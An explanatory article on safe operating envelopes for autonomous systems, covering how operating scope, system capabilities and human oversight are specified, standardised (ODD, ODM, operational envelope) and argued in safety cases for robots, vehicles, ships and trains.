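# Safe operating envelopes for autonomous systems: how scope, capabilities and human oversight are combined to set safety objectives

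## What is a safe operating envelope, and why must an autonomous system have one?

An autonomous system is a machine that can make decisions without direct human control. Examples include self-driving cars, uncrewed ships, delivery drones, driverless trains and many mobile robots, though some need far more human help than others. The system's operating envelope is the set of combinations of conditions, system abilities and human involvement in which its developers have argued that it operates safely. Outside the envelope, the system may still cause no harm, but nobody has argued that it is safe there.

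Driverless trains have run for decades inside very tight envelopes. On the Docklands Light Railway in London, physical barriers limit access to the tracks and a signalling system controls the traffic. McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024), in *The Safety of Autonomy*, note that railways of this kind have good safety records. Roads and office corridors offer much less protection, so engineers have to describe the situations the system will meet, what it can do about them and who will help, and then base a safety argument on that description.

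### One robot, several answers

*Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems* (Osborne and Hawkins) describes robots being developed at the University of York to carry small packages around an office building. Anyone in the building can call a robot to send a package to a colleague. The building has rooms, corridors, stairs and a lift, but the stairways and toilets are out of bounds. The robots work for part of an ordinary working day. The university's general guidance, *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), uses a robot with the same job as a running example and adds that it cannot load or unload packages, so a person has to do that safely.

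Whether a package-carrying robot is safe depends on who is around it, how well lit the building is and who loads it. Hawkins and colleagues judge that a robot that fails to notice someone in its path might bruise an adult but break a small child's bones, so it matters whether children visit the building. Lighting matters because it affects what the robot can detect. Osborne and Hawkins tested sensors on a cardboard box, a five-castor office chair and a transparent container, and no single sensor detected all three in every lighting condition. The person loading the packages also needs to know how, because a badly placed load can fall on somebody's foot however well the robot steers.

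Each answer changes whether the same machine is judged safe. McDermid and colleagues give the example of a humanoid robot that could work in a retirement home or a factory. The hardware might be identical in both places, but the hazards and precautions differ.

### What the operator used to absorb

Conventional machines also need a stated context, but their designers can leave gaps in it because they trust the operator to notice when something odd happens and react sensibly. McDermid and colleagues give the example of driving from York to London, where the driver is told little more than the destination and "fills in" the rest on the way. Without a driver, somebody must settle those details beforehand or give the machine the means to settle them, and the machine lacks the understanding of the world that people acquire as they grow up.

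So designers must do, months or years ahead, work that an operator used to do on the day. They have to think about more than the job itself. A delivery involves a sender, a recipient and a package, but the robot will also meet visitors, other robots and wet floors. Hawkins and colleagues call these encounters "non-mission interactions" and want the analysis to include them.

A person can deal with a scenario the designers didn't anticipate only if they can act in time. The same guidance states that no human operator is available to do this in autonomous operation, which is too strong as a general statement, because the guidance elsewhere allows for systems in which a person monitors the machine and intervenes. A receptionist who finds the robot stuck behind a door can free it, but can do nothing about a collision that takes half a second. For events that fast, the only protection is what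 the designers foresaw.

Osborne and Hawkins concede that completely describing a complex, open environment could be intractable. The other reason for having an envelope is that it reduces how much of the world the designers must think through. If stairways are out of bounds, nobody has to analyse how the robot would behave on them, provided that something actually keeps it off.

### Three ingredients that move together

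A safe operating envelope has three parts. The operating scope defines where, when and for which tasks the system is meant to work, and what may be around it. The autonomous capabilities are the tasks for which the system can sense, understand, decide and act by itself, along with their known limits. Human oversight is any monitoring, approval, intervention or takeover by a person, on board or remote, that the safety argument relies on.

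York's guidance divides the envelope slightly differently. Its "context of safe operation" contains a model of the surroundings, the autonomous capabilities and the operating scenarios. An operating scenario is a sequence of actions and events within the scope, such as a robot and an office worker approaching the same corner from two corridors. The guidance covers human oversight under capabilities, which Hawkins and colleagues say a system may share with people, provided the developers define the limits and the split of responsibilities. This can work in principle, but people also have limits, and a list of what the machine can do is not an obvious place to describe them.

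However one divides the ingredients, none of them can be assessed alone. Osborne and Hawkins describe a driverless shuttle that runs between an airport terminal and its car parks. Its front lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, fails. An analyst cannot judge how serious the failure is without knowing whether the shuttle has to cross junctions, how it deals with pedestrian crossings and how heavy rain affects the sensors that still work. Osborne and Hawkins therefore require engineers to reassess the whole context after a change to any element of it.

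Relaxing one ingredient usually requires more from another. If the office wants deliveries after dark, it can fit the robot with sensors that work in the dark, leave the lights on, or send a person along. Each option might support a sound safety argument, but their costs differ.

Shipping offers a version of this trade in numbers. Rødseth, Wennersberg and Nordahl (2021), in *Towards approval of autonomous ship systems by their operational envelope*, compare two times:

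- T_MR, the maximum response time, is the longest an operator will need to reach the controls, grasp the situation and be ready to act.
- T_DL, the response deadline, is the shortest time for which the automation can keep the ship safe by itself.

If the crew may leave the controls and rely on an alarm to call them back, the time before they must take over (T_DL) has to be longer than the time they may need to respond (T_MR). T_MR is estimated at roughly one minute for a crew member who is awake but busy elsewhere, and about twenty minutes for one who is asleep. Letting the crew sleep therefore means the automation must be able to operate without them for about twenty times as long in the same waters.

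The deadline also differs from one function to another, and the shortest one sets the deadline for the whole ship. If the engine controls could run unattended for six hours but the navigation system could cope for only two minutes, the ship would have a two-minute deadline. Staffing can also depend on conditions. Rødseth and colleagues expect that a bridge might be empty on a night of good weather and fully staffed in port. The same ship's envelope covers both arrangements, so it has to list combinations of scope, capabilities and human oversight. Listing the three separately would permit an empty bridge in a crowded harbour, because each would appear on one of the lists.

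A system can move to a new route without widening its scope if every condition there falls within the ranges that the old argument covered. The same abilities and crew arrangements should then be enough.

### Hazards, risks and two kinds of objective

Safety engineers use a few ordinary words in narrow senses. The *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) defines a hazard as a situation that could threaten human life, health, property or the environment. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted the Code in May 2026 as a non-mandatory instrument, as the classification society DNV reports in *IMO MSC 111* (2026). The Code defines "intolerable risk" but not risk itself, which engineers ordinarily define as the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. An object the robot has not noticed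 is a hazard in any office. The risk is greater in an office with a crèche, and greater still when a wet floor lengthens the robot's stopping distance.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. That use and environment make up the operating envelope, so a safety case must include one. Without it, test results are not even a weak safety case, because there is no claim for them to support.

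The word "objective" causes more trouble because it has two uses that are easy to confuse. A safety objective states how the whole system must behave to keep a hazard sufficiently under control. Hawkins and colleagues call these "system level safety requirements", and one of their examples would suit the office robot: while it is moving and a person is present, it shall give an audible warning. An assurance objective states what developers or operators must do or show. University of York's *Defining required behaviour* sets the objective of defining how a robotic or autonomous system must behave to be sufficiently safe. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British professional network, has published a collection of assurance objectives. One objective in the SCSC (2022) edition is that developers define acceptably safe behaviour for the "platform", meaning the complete car, robot or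 application. SCSC's *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems V4* (2024) keeps the same general aim.

Safety objectives apply to how the robot behaves in operation, such as in a corridor, while assurance objectives apply to the work people do, which is mostly desk work. A developer could therefore meet the assurance objective by writing a good definition of safe behaviour, even if the robot cannot behave that way because its loudspeaker does not work.

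### Drawing the argument

Readers can overlook a missing step in a long prose argument. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at York devised in the early 1990s, presents the argument as a diagram. SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) gives each kind of statement its own shape. Claims, called goals, go in rectangles. Strategies, which explain how smaller claims support a larger one, go in parallelograms. Context, which specifies the circumstances in which a claim holds, goes in boxes with rounded ends. Solutions, which refer to items of evidence, go in circles.

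Four boxes and a circle are enough for a fragment of an argument about the office robot:

- **Goal G1:** "The robot is sufficiently safe in its defined operating context."
- **Context C1, attached to G1:** "Deliveries in rooms and corridors during working hours; no stairways or toilets; a person loads and unloads."
- **Strategy S1, under G1:** "Argument over each hazardous scenario."
- **Goal G2, under S1:** "The robot does not collide with stationary objects on its planned path."
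- **Solution Sn1, under G2:** "Report of object-detection tests."

Two types of arrow join these elements. A solid-headed arrow means "supported by" and runs from G1 to S1, from S1 to G2 and from G2 to the test report. A hollow-headed arrow means "in context of" and runs from G1 to C1. The standard forbids an arrow directly from a strategy to a solution. Evidence must support a particular claim, so a goal like G2 has to come between them. The standard also forbids a goal from supporting itself, even indirectly.

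A full argument would have a goal under S1 for every hazardous scenario, and the pattern in York's guidance adds a claim beside G1 about what happens when the system leaves its context. Even the fragment has a gap. The arrow from G2 to Sn1 means that the test report is supposed to be enough to show that the robot does not hit things, but the tests cover only detection, and a robot can detect a chair and still fail to stop. The argument needs a separate claim about braking, with its own evidence.

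Under the standard's rules, a context box applies to the whole argument below the element it is attached to. If the owner moves the robot to a building with glass partitions, C1 no longer describes the robot's surroundings, and every claim below that element needs to be checked again.

A neat diagram can still be wrong. SCSC is explicit that the notation records what somebody asserts and does not make it true.

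### The competing names

People use several names for the envelope or parts of it. The best known, the car industry's operational design domain (ODD), has no settled meaning. Osborne and Hawkins collected six definitions. One refers to the conditions under which a driving system "is designed to function", another to the domain in which a vehicle "can operate safely". These definitions differ because a car designed to work in fog may not do so safely. Partly because of this confusion, York uses its own term, operational domain model (ODM), for the description of a system's surroundings in any sector.

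Ship researchers also began with the ODD. Fjortoft and Rodseth (2020), in *Using the operational envelope to make autonomous ships safer*, recount that "operational envelope" emerged as a replacement during work on an international terminology standard. Rødseth and colleagues observed that carmakers were aiming to remove the driver altogether, while shipping expected people and automation to share control. A large ship is valuable enough to justify a staffed control centre on shore, and it usually moves slowly enough for someone there to step in. The operational envelope therefore also had to specify how people and automation divide the tasks.

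| Name | Scope | System abilities | Human involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational design domain (cars) | Yes | No | No |
| Operational domain model (York) | Yes | No | No |
| Context of safe operation (York) | Yes | Yes | Only through shared capabilities |
| Operational envelope (ship researchers) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Operational Envelope (MASS Code definition) | As "limitations" | Yes | Not mentioned |

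Like the researchers, Lloyd's Register, which certifies ships, defines an operational envelope that adds system configurations, changes of state and the allocation of tasks between people and automation to the ODD. The maritime industry still uses these terms inconsistently. When Rødseth and colleagues compared guidelines for approving autonomous ships, they found that the Japanese classification society ClassNK was using "ODD" for something close to their own operational envelope. The IMO Code now defines both terms, and its ODD includes component failures inside the ship as well as conditions outside it. A car engineer who reads "within the ODD" in a ship's documents could easily think it covers only the weather, the traffic and the route.

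## How is the operating scope described, and in how much detail?

Carmakers can describe a car's operational design domain (ODD), the conditions it is designed to drive in, using a shared list from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The list is *Road Vehicles* (2023), usually known as ISO 34503. Without it, two engineers describing the same road from memory would probably list different things, because one might forget fog and the other roadworks. ISO intended the list mainly for cars at levels 3 and 4 of driving automation. A level 3 car drives itself but may call on a person to take over, while a level 4 car needs no such help inside its ODD. A level 5 car could drive anywhere, so its ODD would have no limits.

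### The car industry's list

ISO divides operating conditions into three classes and subdivides each of them several times:

- Scenery elements stay where they are. They include zones, junctions, temporary structures and the drivable area, which has its own attributes for type, geometry, lanes, signs, edges and surface. Traffic lights and movable bridges count as scenery, although they change.
- Environmental conditions cover weather, particulates in the air, lighting and, less obviously, the vehicle's data connection.
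- Dynamic elements are the other road users and the automated vehicle itself.

An entry for the airport shuttle described earlier might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Class | Statement |
|---|---|
| Scenery | Include the service road between the terminal and the car parks |
| Scenery | Exclude roundabouts |
| Environment | Include rainfall up to 10 mm per hour |
| Environment | Exclude snowfall |
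| Dynamic elements | Include cars, cyclists and pedestrians |
| Dynamic elements | Include own speed up to 30 km/h |
| Condition | If rainfall exceeds 4 mm per hour, own speed up to 15 km/h only |

ISO's format provides for inclusions, exclusions and conditions, and it calls for objective boundaries. If the boundary were "heavy rain", the operator and the manufacturer could disagree about whether the rain had reached it while the shuttle was in service. The conditional row is also needed because the entry would otherwise permit full speed in a downpour.

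The list began with PAS 1883, a specification that Britain's national standards body, BSI, published in 2020 and ISO drew on. BSI has since rewritten PAS 1883 as a free guide to the international standard, *Operational design domain. Implementation of BS ISO 34503:2023. Guide* (2025). The guide explains the grammar of the statements more fully and adds attributes for types of motor vehicle and for vulnerable road users, such as cyclists, pedestrians and horse riders. According to BSI's outline of its scope, it also covers how to describe wind and rainfall in space and time. Rainfall can vary across a town, so a single figure may not describe the conditions where a shuttle is operating.

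Whoever writes the entry decides how much detail to give. A city council might write one when it buys a shuttle service, and a manufacturer might write a much longer one to support a safety case. But ISO makes anyone who picks a broad attribute responsible for its predefined subattributes, so a council that writes "junctions" also has to consider roundabouts.

### Designed for, and deployed in

An ODD describes one driving system. ISO uses a separate term, the target operational domain, for the conditions in the place where somebody wants to use that system. If it snows at the airport five days a year, snow is part of the target domain but outside the shuttle's ODD. The operator could suspend the service on those days, or the developer could equip the shuttle for snow and extend the safety argument. ISO also uses the term current operational domain for the conditions around the vehicle at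 a given moment.

ISO's text is inconsistent about which domain should be larger. In one passage, ISO expects the target domain to contain more than the ODD, which is usually the case. In another, it expects the ODD to contain everything in the target domain, which is what a buyer should ask for. Where the target domain does contain more, the developer needs measures to reduce the risk, including a fallback manoeuvre for when the vehicle leaves its ODD. ISO expects some gap in every practical case, because no ODD will list everything that can happen at a real site. It also advises testing outside the ODD, to guard against people using the system in situations it wasn't designed for.

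In *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, Shakeri (2024) attributes part of the confusion to ISO calling its list of road types and weather an operational design domain (ODD) taxonomy. An ODD changes whenever engineers change a sensor, but the list stays the same. Shakeri would call the list a taxonomy of the operational domain, the surroundings in which vehicles in general move. An ODD is then the part of that domain for which engineers designed a particular vehicle.

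### China adds the driver and the car

*The Design of Operational Design Condition for Automated Driving System* argues that the ODD should be replaced by a wider "operational design condition" (ODC), which includes the internal state of the vehicle, because a car can be on the right road in good weather and still be unfit to drive itself if a sensor has failed or the person meant to take over has fallen asleep. ISO covers such conditions in an annex that is for information only.

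China has based a national standard, GB/T 45312-2025, on the wider term, "operational design condition" (State Administration for Market Regulation, *Intelligent and connected vehicles*, 2025). The standard took effect on 28 February 2025, the day it was issued. According to *自动驾驶汽车的设计运行条件具体指什么？*, by the Chinese motoring account 车圈寻访社 (2026), it covers the vehicle's speed, acceleration and the health of parts such as the sensors and the high-definition map, as well as the surroundings. For systems that share the driving with a person, it also covers the driver's attention, posture and seat belt use.

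For many elements, the manufacturer must declare "allowed" or "not allowed"; for others, the manufacturer gives a range or a degree of severity. The system has to recognise an element whether or not it is allowed. It must keep driving if the element is allowed, and otherwise either not start or stop driving in a controlled way. Some of the elements are very specific. The road surface has entries for cracks, ruts, settlement, potholes, bulges and loose material, as well as for coverings such as mud, ice, leaves, oil and standing water. A manufacturer can also specify the longest stretch of missing lane markings that the car will tolerate.

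The standard also requires that the driving system be able to identify every element in the definition continuously. This prevents manufacturers from writing limits that the car cannot enforce, but it is demanding. If a manufacturer permits potholes up to a certain size, the car must be able to judge the size of a pothole. If the car cannot detect ice reliably, the manufacturer cannot properly include ice in the definition, even though ice affects braking. Having a dispatcher check for ice before a trip would not satisfy the rule, because the car itself must be able to identify it. ISO 34503 does not include monitoring requirements.

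A companion standard, *GB/T 44721-2024 Intelligent and connected vehicle* (2024), permits activation only within the declared conditions. Manufacturers' declarations are still difficult to compare. According to *Open Platform for Automated Driving Operational Design Conditions*, the open registry OpenODC exists partly because each manufacturer uses its own format, which prevents regulators and test laboratories from making like-for-like comparisons.

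### A description or an instruction?

The shuttle's entry includes a limit on the shuttle's own speed, and engineers disagree about whether such a limit belongs in an ODD. According to Osborne and Hawkins, Krzysztof Czarnecki of the University of Waterloo lets an ODD restrict the environment, the vehicle's behaviour and the vehicle's state. Osborne and Hawkins reply that safety requirements should restrict behaviour, and they would keep requirements out of the ODD entirely. ISO lists the automated vehicle among the dynamic elements, which puts it closer to Czarnecki's position. The Chinese standard is also closer to his.

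Suppose the shuttle hits somebody at 40 km/h. If the 30 km/h limit is part of the scope, the shuttle was already outside its scope, so the collision doesn't disprove the claim that it is safe within that scope. If the limit is a safety requirement, the shuttle broke it inside the scope and the safety case has failed. Osborne and Hawkins have the stronger argument here. A developer controls the shuttle's speed but not the snow, so a safety case should not let both count as excuses. The person deciding whether to switch the system on may still want to see the speed limit alongside the weather conditions, and the developer can list it there as long as it is also a safety requirement.

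A second disagreement is about what the description is for. Gyllenhammar and colleagues, whom Osborne and Hawkins cite, see the ODD mainly as a way to limit safety analysis to what is necessary, as long as the models are complete and correct. Osborne and Hawkins argue instead that the model needs only as much detail as the analysis requires, but that the analysis must always be complete, correct and defensible.

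Their operational domain model (ODM) follows from that view and is meant to inform safety analysis. The "operational" part gives the times and duration of operation, along with any restrictions. The "domain" part covers the environment and the objects in it, with general elements such as weather and particular ones such as roads. The "model" is the diagram that shows them. The restrictions fit a little awkwardly, because they mean that the description also limits where the robot may go. Osborne and Hawkins say that a ban on stairways, for example, comes from the customer and is not a safety requirement as such, though it may happen to help safety. They also accept the researcher Siddartha Khastgir's definition of the ODD as the environment for which a system is designed and in which it can operate safely. They object mainly to the number of other definitions in use.

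### A railway line as a series of states

*Milestone Determination for Autonomous Railway Operation* (H, McD and colleagues, 2025) applies the ODM to trains but changes its meaning. It uses ODD for the hazards that a given system can deal with, and ODM for the hazards that any system is likely to face in a given environment. This use of ODM is close to ISO's target operational domain. Hawkins and colleagues instead define the ODM as the scope within which a particular system can be shown to be acceptably safe. In a railway document, the term could therefore have either meaning.

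Railways suit a route-by-route description because the signals, platforms and tunnels on a line are fixed, and drivers already learn a route before they work it. H and colleagues represent the route as a state machine, a diagram of states (such as "cruise" and "station approach") and the transitions between them. The transitions are "milestones", cues at which the train's task changes. For example, the train should move from cruising to approaching the station when the edge of a platform comes into view. The milestone does not specify how hard to brake, so a railway professional has to help set the figures for each state.

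They tested whether this context helps a computer predict the next power or brake command. In a train simulator they made 25 runs from Swalwell Junction to Newcastle and collected more than two million data points. The baseline was a naive Bayes classifier, which treats each observation as independent and gives them all equal weight. Their alternative chose the command *I* that maximised

P(*I*) × ∏ P(*o* | *I*)^w_o

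where P(*I*) is the prior probability of the command, P(*o* | *I*) is the probability of an observation *o* given that command, and w_o is the weight of that observation in the current state. While the train cruised, speed and the speed limit each had a weight of 150 per cent and acceleration had only 10. When it was braking, acceleration also rose to 150.

In the cruising state, accuracy rose from 65–75 per cent with the baseline to about 80 per cent with the weights, and to about 90 per cent when the model also received previous commands. But for engine checks, the weights alone did slightly worse than the baseline, at about 60 per cent compared with 65, and adding previous commands raised accuracy to about 85 per cent.

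These results support the idea that different facts matter on different parts of a route. They provide little evidence about safety, since the model was predicting commands on one simulated line and the professional had tuned its weights for the best results. The simulator also supplied the train's exact position and a perfect memory of earlier states. H and colleagues struggled to reproduce that memory outside the simulator, and they do not settle how a real train would reliably detect that it had passed a milestone.

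### Too little detail, and too much

A scope can list every object in a building and still omit details that matter for safety. An office robot's lidar may not detect a glass door, so Hawkins and colleagues want the ODM to specify what the doors and walls are made of. For a shuttle in a pedestrian area, they would replace "people" with separate entries for adults and children, because the differences between them affect safety.

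Distance can also be the missing detail, since an entry that says only "signals" would hide a detector's failure to find them from far away. British train drivers should be able to see a signal for four to eight seconds before passing it, which at 125 mph is 220 to 440 metres away. H and colleagues photographed green signals from 400 metres, and a detector based on OSDaR23, a public set of railway images, made no valid detections in the photographs.

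Listing every combination of conditions in an operating scope quickly becomes impractical. A scope with twelve attributes, each with five possible values, has 5¹² = 244,140,625 combinations. Checking one per second would take nearly eight years. Some combinations, such as snow at 30 °C, could never occur, but removing them would still leave too many to check.

Osborne and Hawkins use the example of an office robot to show the problems with the exhaustive approach. The analyst divides moving objects into living and mechanical ones, then divides people by height, build, age, clothing and headgear. Furniture is described by type, dimensions, colour, texture and opacity. The robot is then required to detect and classify all of these. As a result, the developers may buy sensors the robot doesn't need, or fit its recognition software too closely to the training data.

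They recommend starting coarse. The first model of the office says only that there are moving objects, living or mechanical, and static ones, such as furniture, walls and doors. At that stage the analyst can conclude that the robot must detect objects and keep its distance, but not yet whether it must tell one kind from another. The work then goes round a loop:

1. The engineers make or revise design decisions, such as the choice of sensors.
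2. They update the description of the scope, the capabilities and the operating scenarios.
3. They analyse all of these together for safety.
4. They revise the safety requirements and start again.

It can be better to leave some detail out of the scope description until design choices have been made. Rain or a spilt drink might make the floor slippery or cover a camera lens, but engineers cannot tell which effect matters until they have chosen the tyres and the camera. An early entry for "rainfall" could therefore put detail in the wrong place. In York's own robot project, the first round of analysis showed that the available sensors might miss certain static objects. The next version of the model named those objects and gave values for the angle, brightness and temperature of the light, taken from the building's design.

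Analysis can also reduce the detail needed. In one worked example, Osborne and Hawkins divide brightness into two ranges, at or below 11 lux and above it, because that boundary matters when lights and an infrared camera fail together. If nine attributes in the twelve-attribute scope needed only two values and the other three kept all five, 64,000 combinations would remain, which is still a lot but few enough for software to work through.

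The method's weakness is that the analyst must find missing details by analysing the model that lacks them. If the model includes a door and nobody considers that it might be glass, several iterations can miss the problem. Choosing a lidar should prompt the question, because its trouble with transparent surfaces is well known, but a less familiar sensor is less likely to do so. Hawkins and colleagues require developers to validate the model's scope and level of detail and to record the results, which at least gives others a chance to notice what is missing. Osborne and Hawkins tried their approach on a single application and said that it needed further iterations before they could be confident in it.

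### The scope as a set

Mathematics cannot choose the right level of detail, but it can remove doubt about what an entry means. Shakeri starts with attributes A₁ to A_n, each with a set of possible values D₁ to D_n. The operational domain is every combination of those values:

OD = D₁ × D₂ × … × D_n

A specification is a finite list of statements about the attributes, and the ODD is the part of the domain that they pick out. Shakeri's example is a system that may operate on motorways, where pedestrians are prohibited, at up to 60 km/h. As formal statements, these become:

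- A₁ = motorway
- A₂ = false, where A₂ records whether a pedestrian is present
- A₃ < 60 km/h

Each attribute takes its value at a particular time and place, so the same stretch of motorway can be inside the ODD at noon and outside it a minute later, if somebody climbs over the barrier. Writing the statements formally also reveals small decisions about what they mean. "Up to 60" normally includes 60, but the formal statement excludes it. Similarly, A₂ concerns whether pedestrians are present, which is different from the rule that "pedestrians are prohibited".

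A list of separate limits like this cannot express how one condition depends on another. In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) give the example of a car whose minimum turning radius depends on its speed. Experts can often state the range of each attribute but may find it almost impossible to write down all the dependencies beforehand, especially when weather is involved.

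### Deriving the boundary from data

Christensen and colleagues, who work at the German Aerospace Center, propose to derive the ODD from recorded operating conditions. They treat each recorded condition as a point in a space with one dimension for each attribute. Around each recorded point x_i they place a smooth bump, which gives any other condition x an affinity between 0 and 1:

α_i(x) = exp(−½ (x − x_i)ᵀ Σ_i⁻¹ (x − x_i))

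The matrix Σ_i sets the width of the bump. Points with close neighbours get wide bumps and isolated points get narrow ones, so a single stray record does not claim much territory. The method then combines the bumps:

α(x) = 1 − ∏ (1 − α_i(x))

If two recorded points give a new condition affinities of 0.8 and 0.5, the total is 1 − (0.2 × 0.5) = 0.9. The condition counts as inside the ODD if its total reaches a threshold. To set the threshold, the developer holds back some valid records and decides what share of such records the boundary may wrongly exclude. If some records are known to be outside the ODD, the method also shrinks the most influential bumps until the totals for all of those records fall below a chosen limit.

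The main test used two preliminary aircraft collision-avoidance systems, one vertical and one horizontal. The true ODD was known for both, so Christensen and colleagues could check the derived boundary against it with a million test points per system. They drew half of the points evenly across the full range of conditions, after widening the range of each continuous attribute by 10 per cent, and placed the other half near recorded points. The threshold allowed the boundary to exclude 10 per cent of valid records.

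| | Vertical system | Horizontal system |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded points used | 622,110 | 385,925 |
| Test points truly inside the ODD | 78.9% | 73.8% |
| Accepted points that were truly inside (precision) | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| Truly inside points that were accepted (recall) | 59.2% | 46.1% |

The conditions the method accepted were nearly always valid, but it rejected about two-fifths of the valid conditions for the vertical system and more than half for the horizontal one. These rates are far above the 10 per cent allowance because the allowance applies to conditions like the recorded ones, and the records did not cover large parts of the true ODD. Rejecting a valid condition is safer than accepting an invalid one, but it would cause needless alarms or refusals whenever an aircraft entered a valid but unrecorded condition.

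Christensen and colleagues also compared the method with a convex hull, which stretches a surface around all the recorded points and includes everything inside. When they removed a region from the vertical system's data, the hull wrongly accepted 54.7 per cent of test points from that region, compared with 4.2 per cent for the new method. The new method's rate fell to 0.55 per cent once it had examples from the region marked as outside. On a synthetic ring-shaped domain, the hull scored slightly higher on overall overlap (0.898 against 0.892), but its errors lay further from the true boundary.

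The derived region can still be inaccurate when data are sparse. In a synthetic test with five dimensions and few points, its overlap with the true region was at most 0.029 (1 is a perfect match) under the standard width setting and a fixed threshold. Another width setting raised the overlap to as much as 0.591. Calibrating the threshold kept wrongful exclusions near their target in that case, but a developer with few records should not put much trust in the shape of the boundary.

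A more basic limitation is that the method finds where data are dense, which may not be where operation is safe. If pilots or drivers regularly did something dangerous without an accident, the method would include it in the ODD. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge this and offer the result as one piece of evidence in a wider safety case, alongside expert judgement. They have not tested what happens when records are mislabelled or when conditions in service differ from those during development. Someone also has to choose the attributes before recording starts. If door material is not recorded, the method cannot separate glass doors from other doors when it sets the boundary.

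## How are the system's capabilities established and matched to the scope?

Listing glass doors in the operating scope helps only if someone also finds out whether the robot can detect them. Developers record this, along with the system's other abilities and limits, in a capability model.

### A list of abilities, with limits

Osborne and Hawkins sort capabilities under four headings: sense, understand, decide and act. The capabilities below are theirs, and the limits are examples of what the developers of an office robot would have to state.

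| Heading | Capability | A limit to state |
|---|---|---|
| Sense | Identify objects and environmental conditions | Materials the sensors miss, and in what light |
| Understand | Classify objects; work out its own position | How far the position estimate can drift |
| Decide | Plan the delivery and the path | Time needed to replan when somebody blocks a corridor |
| Act | Change speed and direction | Stopping distance on a wet floor |

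The headings overlap a little. Osborne and Hawkins put identifying an object under "sense", while Hawkins and colleagues count detecting an object in the robot's path as understanding. Both keep the decision separate, which is useful after a collision because a robot that failed to detect a chair needs a different repair from one that detected it and kept moving.

Early in a project, engineers can state only what the system must do. Its limits emerge as they make design choices. If the developers choose a cheaper camera that performs poorly in dim light, the model should include that limit. Osborne and Hawkins also want the model to include the data that the system gives its operator or monitor while it runs, but they exclude beliefs that users form from its marketing.

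A level of autonomy is too coarse a description of a system's capabilities to match them to a scope. Two cars could both be "level 4" even if one detected pedestrians at 100 metres in rain and the other at 40. An analyst who knew only the level could not work out a safe speed for either.

A plain list also doesn't show how capabilities depend on each other. *Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring* (Nolte, Jatzkowski and colleagues, 2020) traces a line of research that represents these dependencies as "ability and skill graphs", with a quality measure for each capability. In such a graph, changing lanes might depend on detecting vehicles behind, which depends on a rear radar. If mud covers the radar, engineers can see that the car should stop changing lanes but can still follow its own lane. A simple fault monitor would report only that the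 radar had stopped working.

### Matching in both directions

The scope determines which capabilities the system needs. Ferreira and Fallahi (2026), in *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture*, write this demand as a matrix with a row for each operating condition and a column for each capability. A cell contains 1 if the condition requires the capability and 0 if it does not. They then estimate what each sensor fitted to the car contributes:

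q = B × M × A

B is the sensor's normal contribution to the capability, M adjusts it for the operating condition, and A is the share still available after a fault. Each sensor's contribution, q, is combined with the others as 1 − ∏(1 − q), the same form that Christensen and colleagues used for recorded operating conditions. If a camera contributes 0.3 in the dark and a lidar 0.8, together they give 1 − (0.7 × 0.2) = 0.86, but if the lidar fails, only 0.3 remains. Ferreira and Fallahi scale such results against a reference design and compare them with a required minimum. Computing, power and the other layers must also pass, because the weakest layer sets the capability. A separate check covers direction, since a car could detect objects well overall and still have a blind spot at one corner.

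Ferreira and Fallahi warn against reading the formula as the probability that at least one sensor succeeds, although it looks like one. Fog can weaken a camera and a lidar together, and engineers have to model such shared weaknesses separately. The case study uses synthetic values, so it demonstrates the calculation but doesn't show that any real car is safe.

Measured limits can also shrink the scope. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) applies this idea to automated valet parking. The analysis starts from failures, such as failing to detect an object, and identifies the relevant attributes of the scope, such as whether the car park is open or enclosed. Decision trees trained on operational data then set the boundaries of the domain, which can change as data accumulate. Moving a boundary inward is cautious, but moving it outward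 automatically would admit conditions that the safety argument had not yet covered.

### What the office robot could not detect

York's office robot shows how a test result can alter both the scope and the design. Osborne and Hawkins tested its sensors in a laboratory on the three objects their safety analysis picked out: a cardboard box, a five-castor office chair and a transparent container. They varied the brightness, colour temperature and angle of the light, and also tested in darkness.

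No single sensor worked for all three in every light. Osborne and Hawkins concluded that the robot needed both its lidar and its "point cloud", a set of 3D points that presumably came from a depth camera, to detect static objects without lighting. These two became its minimum equipment list, the equipment that must be working for the robot to operate in the dark.

The list led to new safety requirements and helped identify combinations of faults and conditions that would put the robot outside its scope. A failed lidar might be tolerable in a bright corridor if the other sensors could compensate, but not in a dark one. The robot can apply this distinction only if it can detect which sensors are working, so the next design step was to acquire equipment to monitor them.

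This is a single application, and Osborne and Hawkins summarise the results without giving detection rates or distances. Another developer could copy the procedure but would need new tests to draw up its own list. The tests also cover only objects that somebody already suspected would be difficult.

### Capabilities learned from data

Some of a lidar's limits, such as its trouble with transparent surfaces, follow from physics. The limits of a learned capability are harder to predict. In supervised learning, a computer adjusts a model until it reproduces the labels on a set of examples, and the developers hope it will also label new examples correctly. They have no detailed specification of how the model should treat every image, so they can claim only as much about its capability as the data and tests support.

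York's method for building that claim is AMLAS, which Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) set out in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. It has six stages, covering the component's role in the system, its safety requirements, the data, the training, the verification and the deployment. Each stage provides evidence for a safety case about the learned component. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, work through the example of a car that must detect stop signs:

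- When a stop sign on the planned path is within 80 metres, the detector must find it in the correct location in 95 per cent of video frames.
- The probability of detecting a stop sign that does not exist must be below 1 per cent in each frame.
- The detected position must be within 1.2 metres of the true one.

These figures can be interpreted only together with the rest of the car's systems. At 30 frames per second, a false-detection rate just under 1 per cent would produce a false stop sign about every three seconds, so the decision software has to check for agreement across several frames. This check helps less with missed signs, because a branch that hides a sign in one frame will probably hide it in the next.

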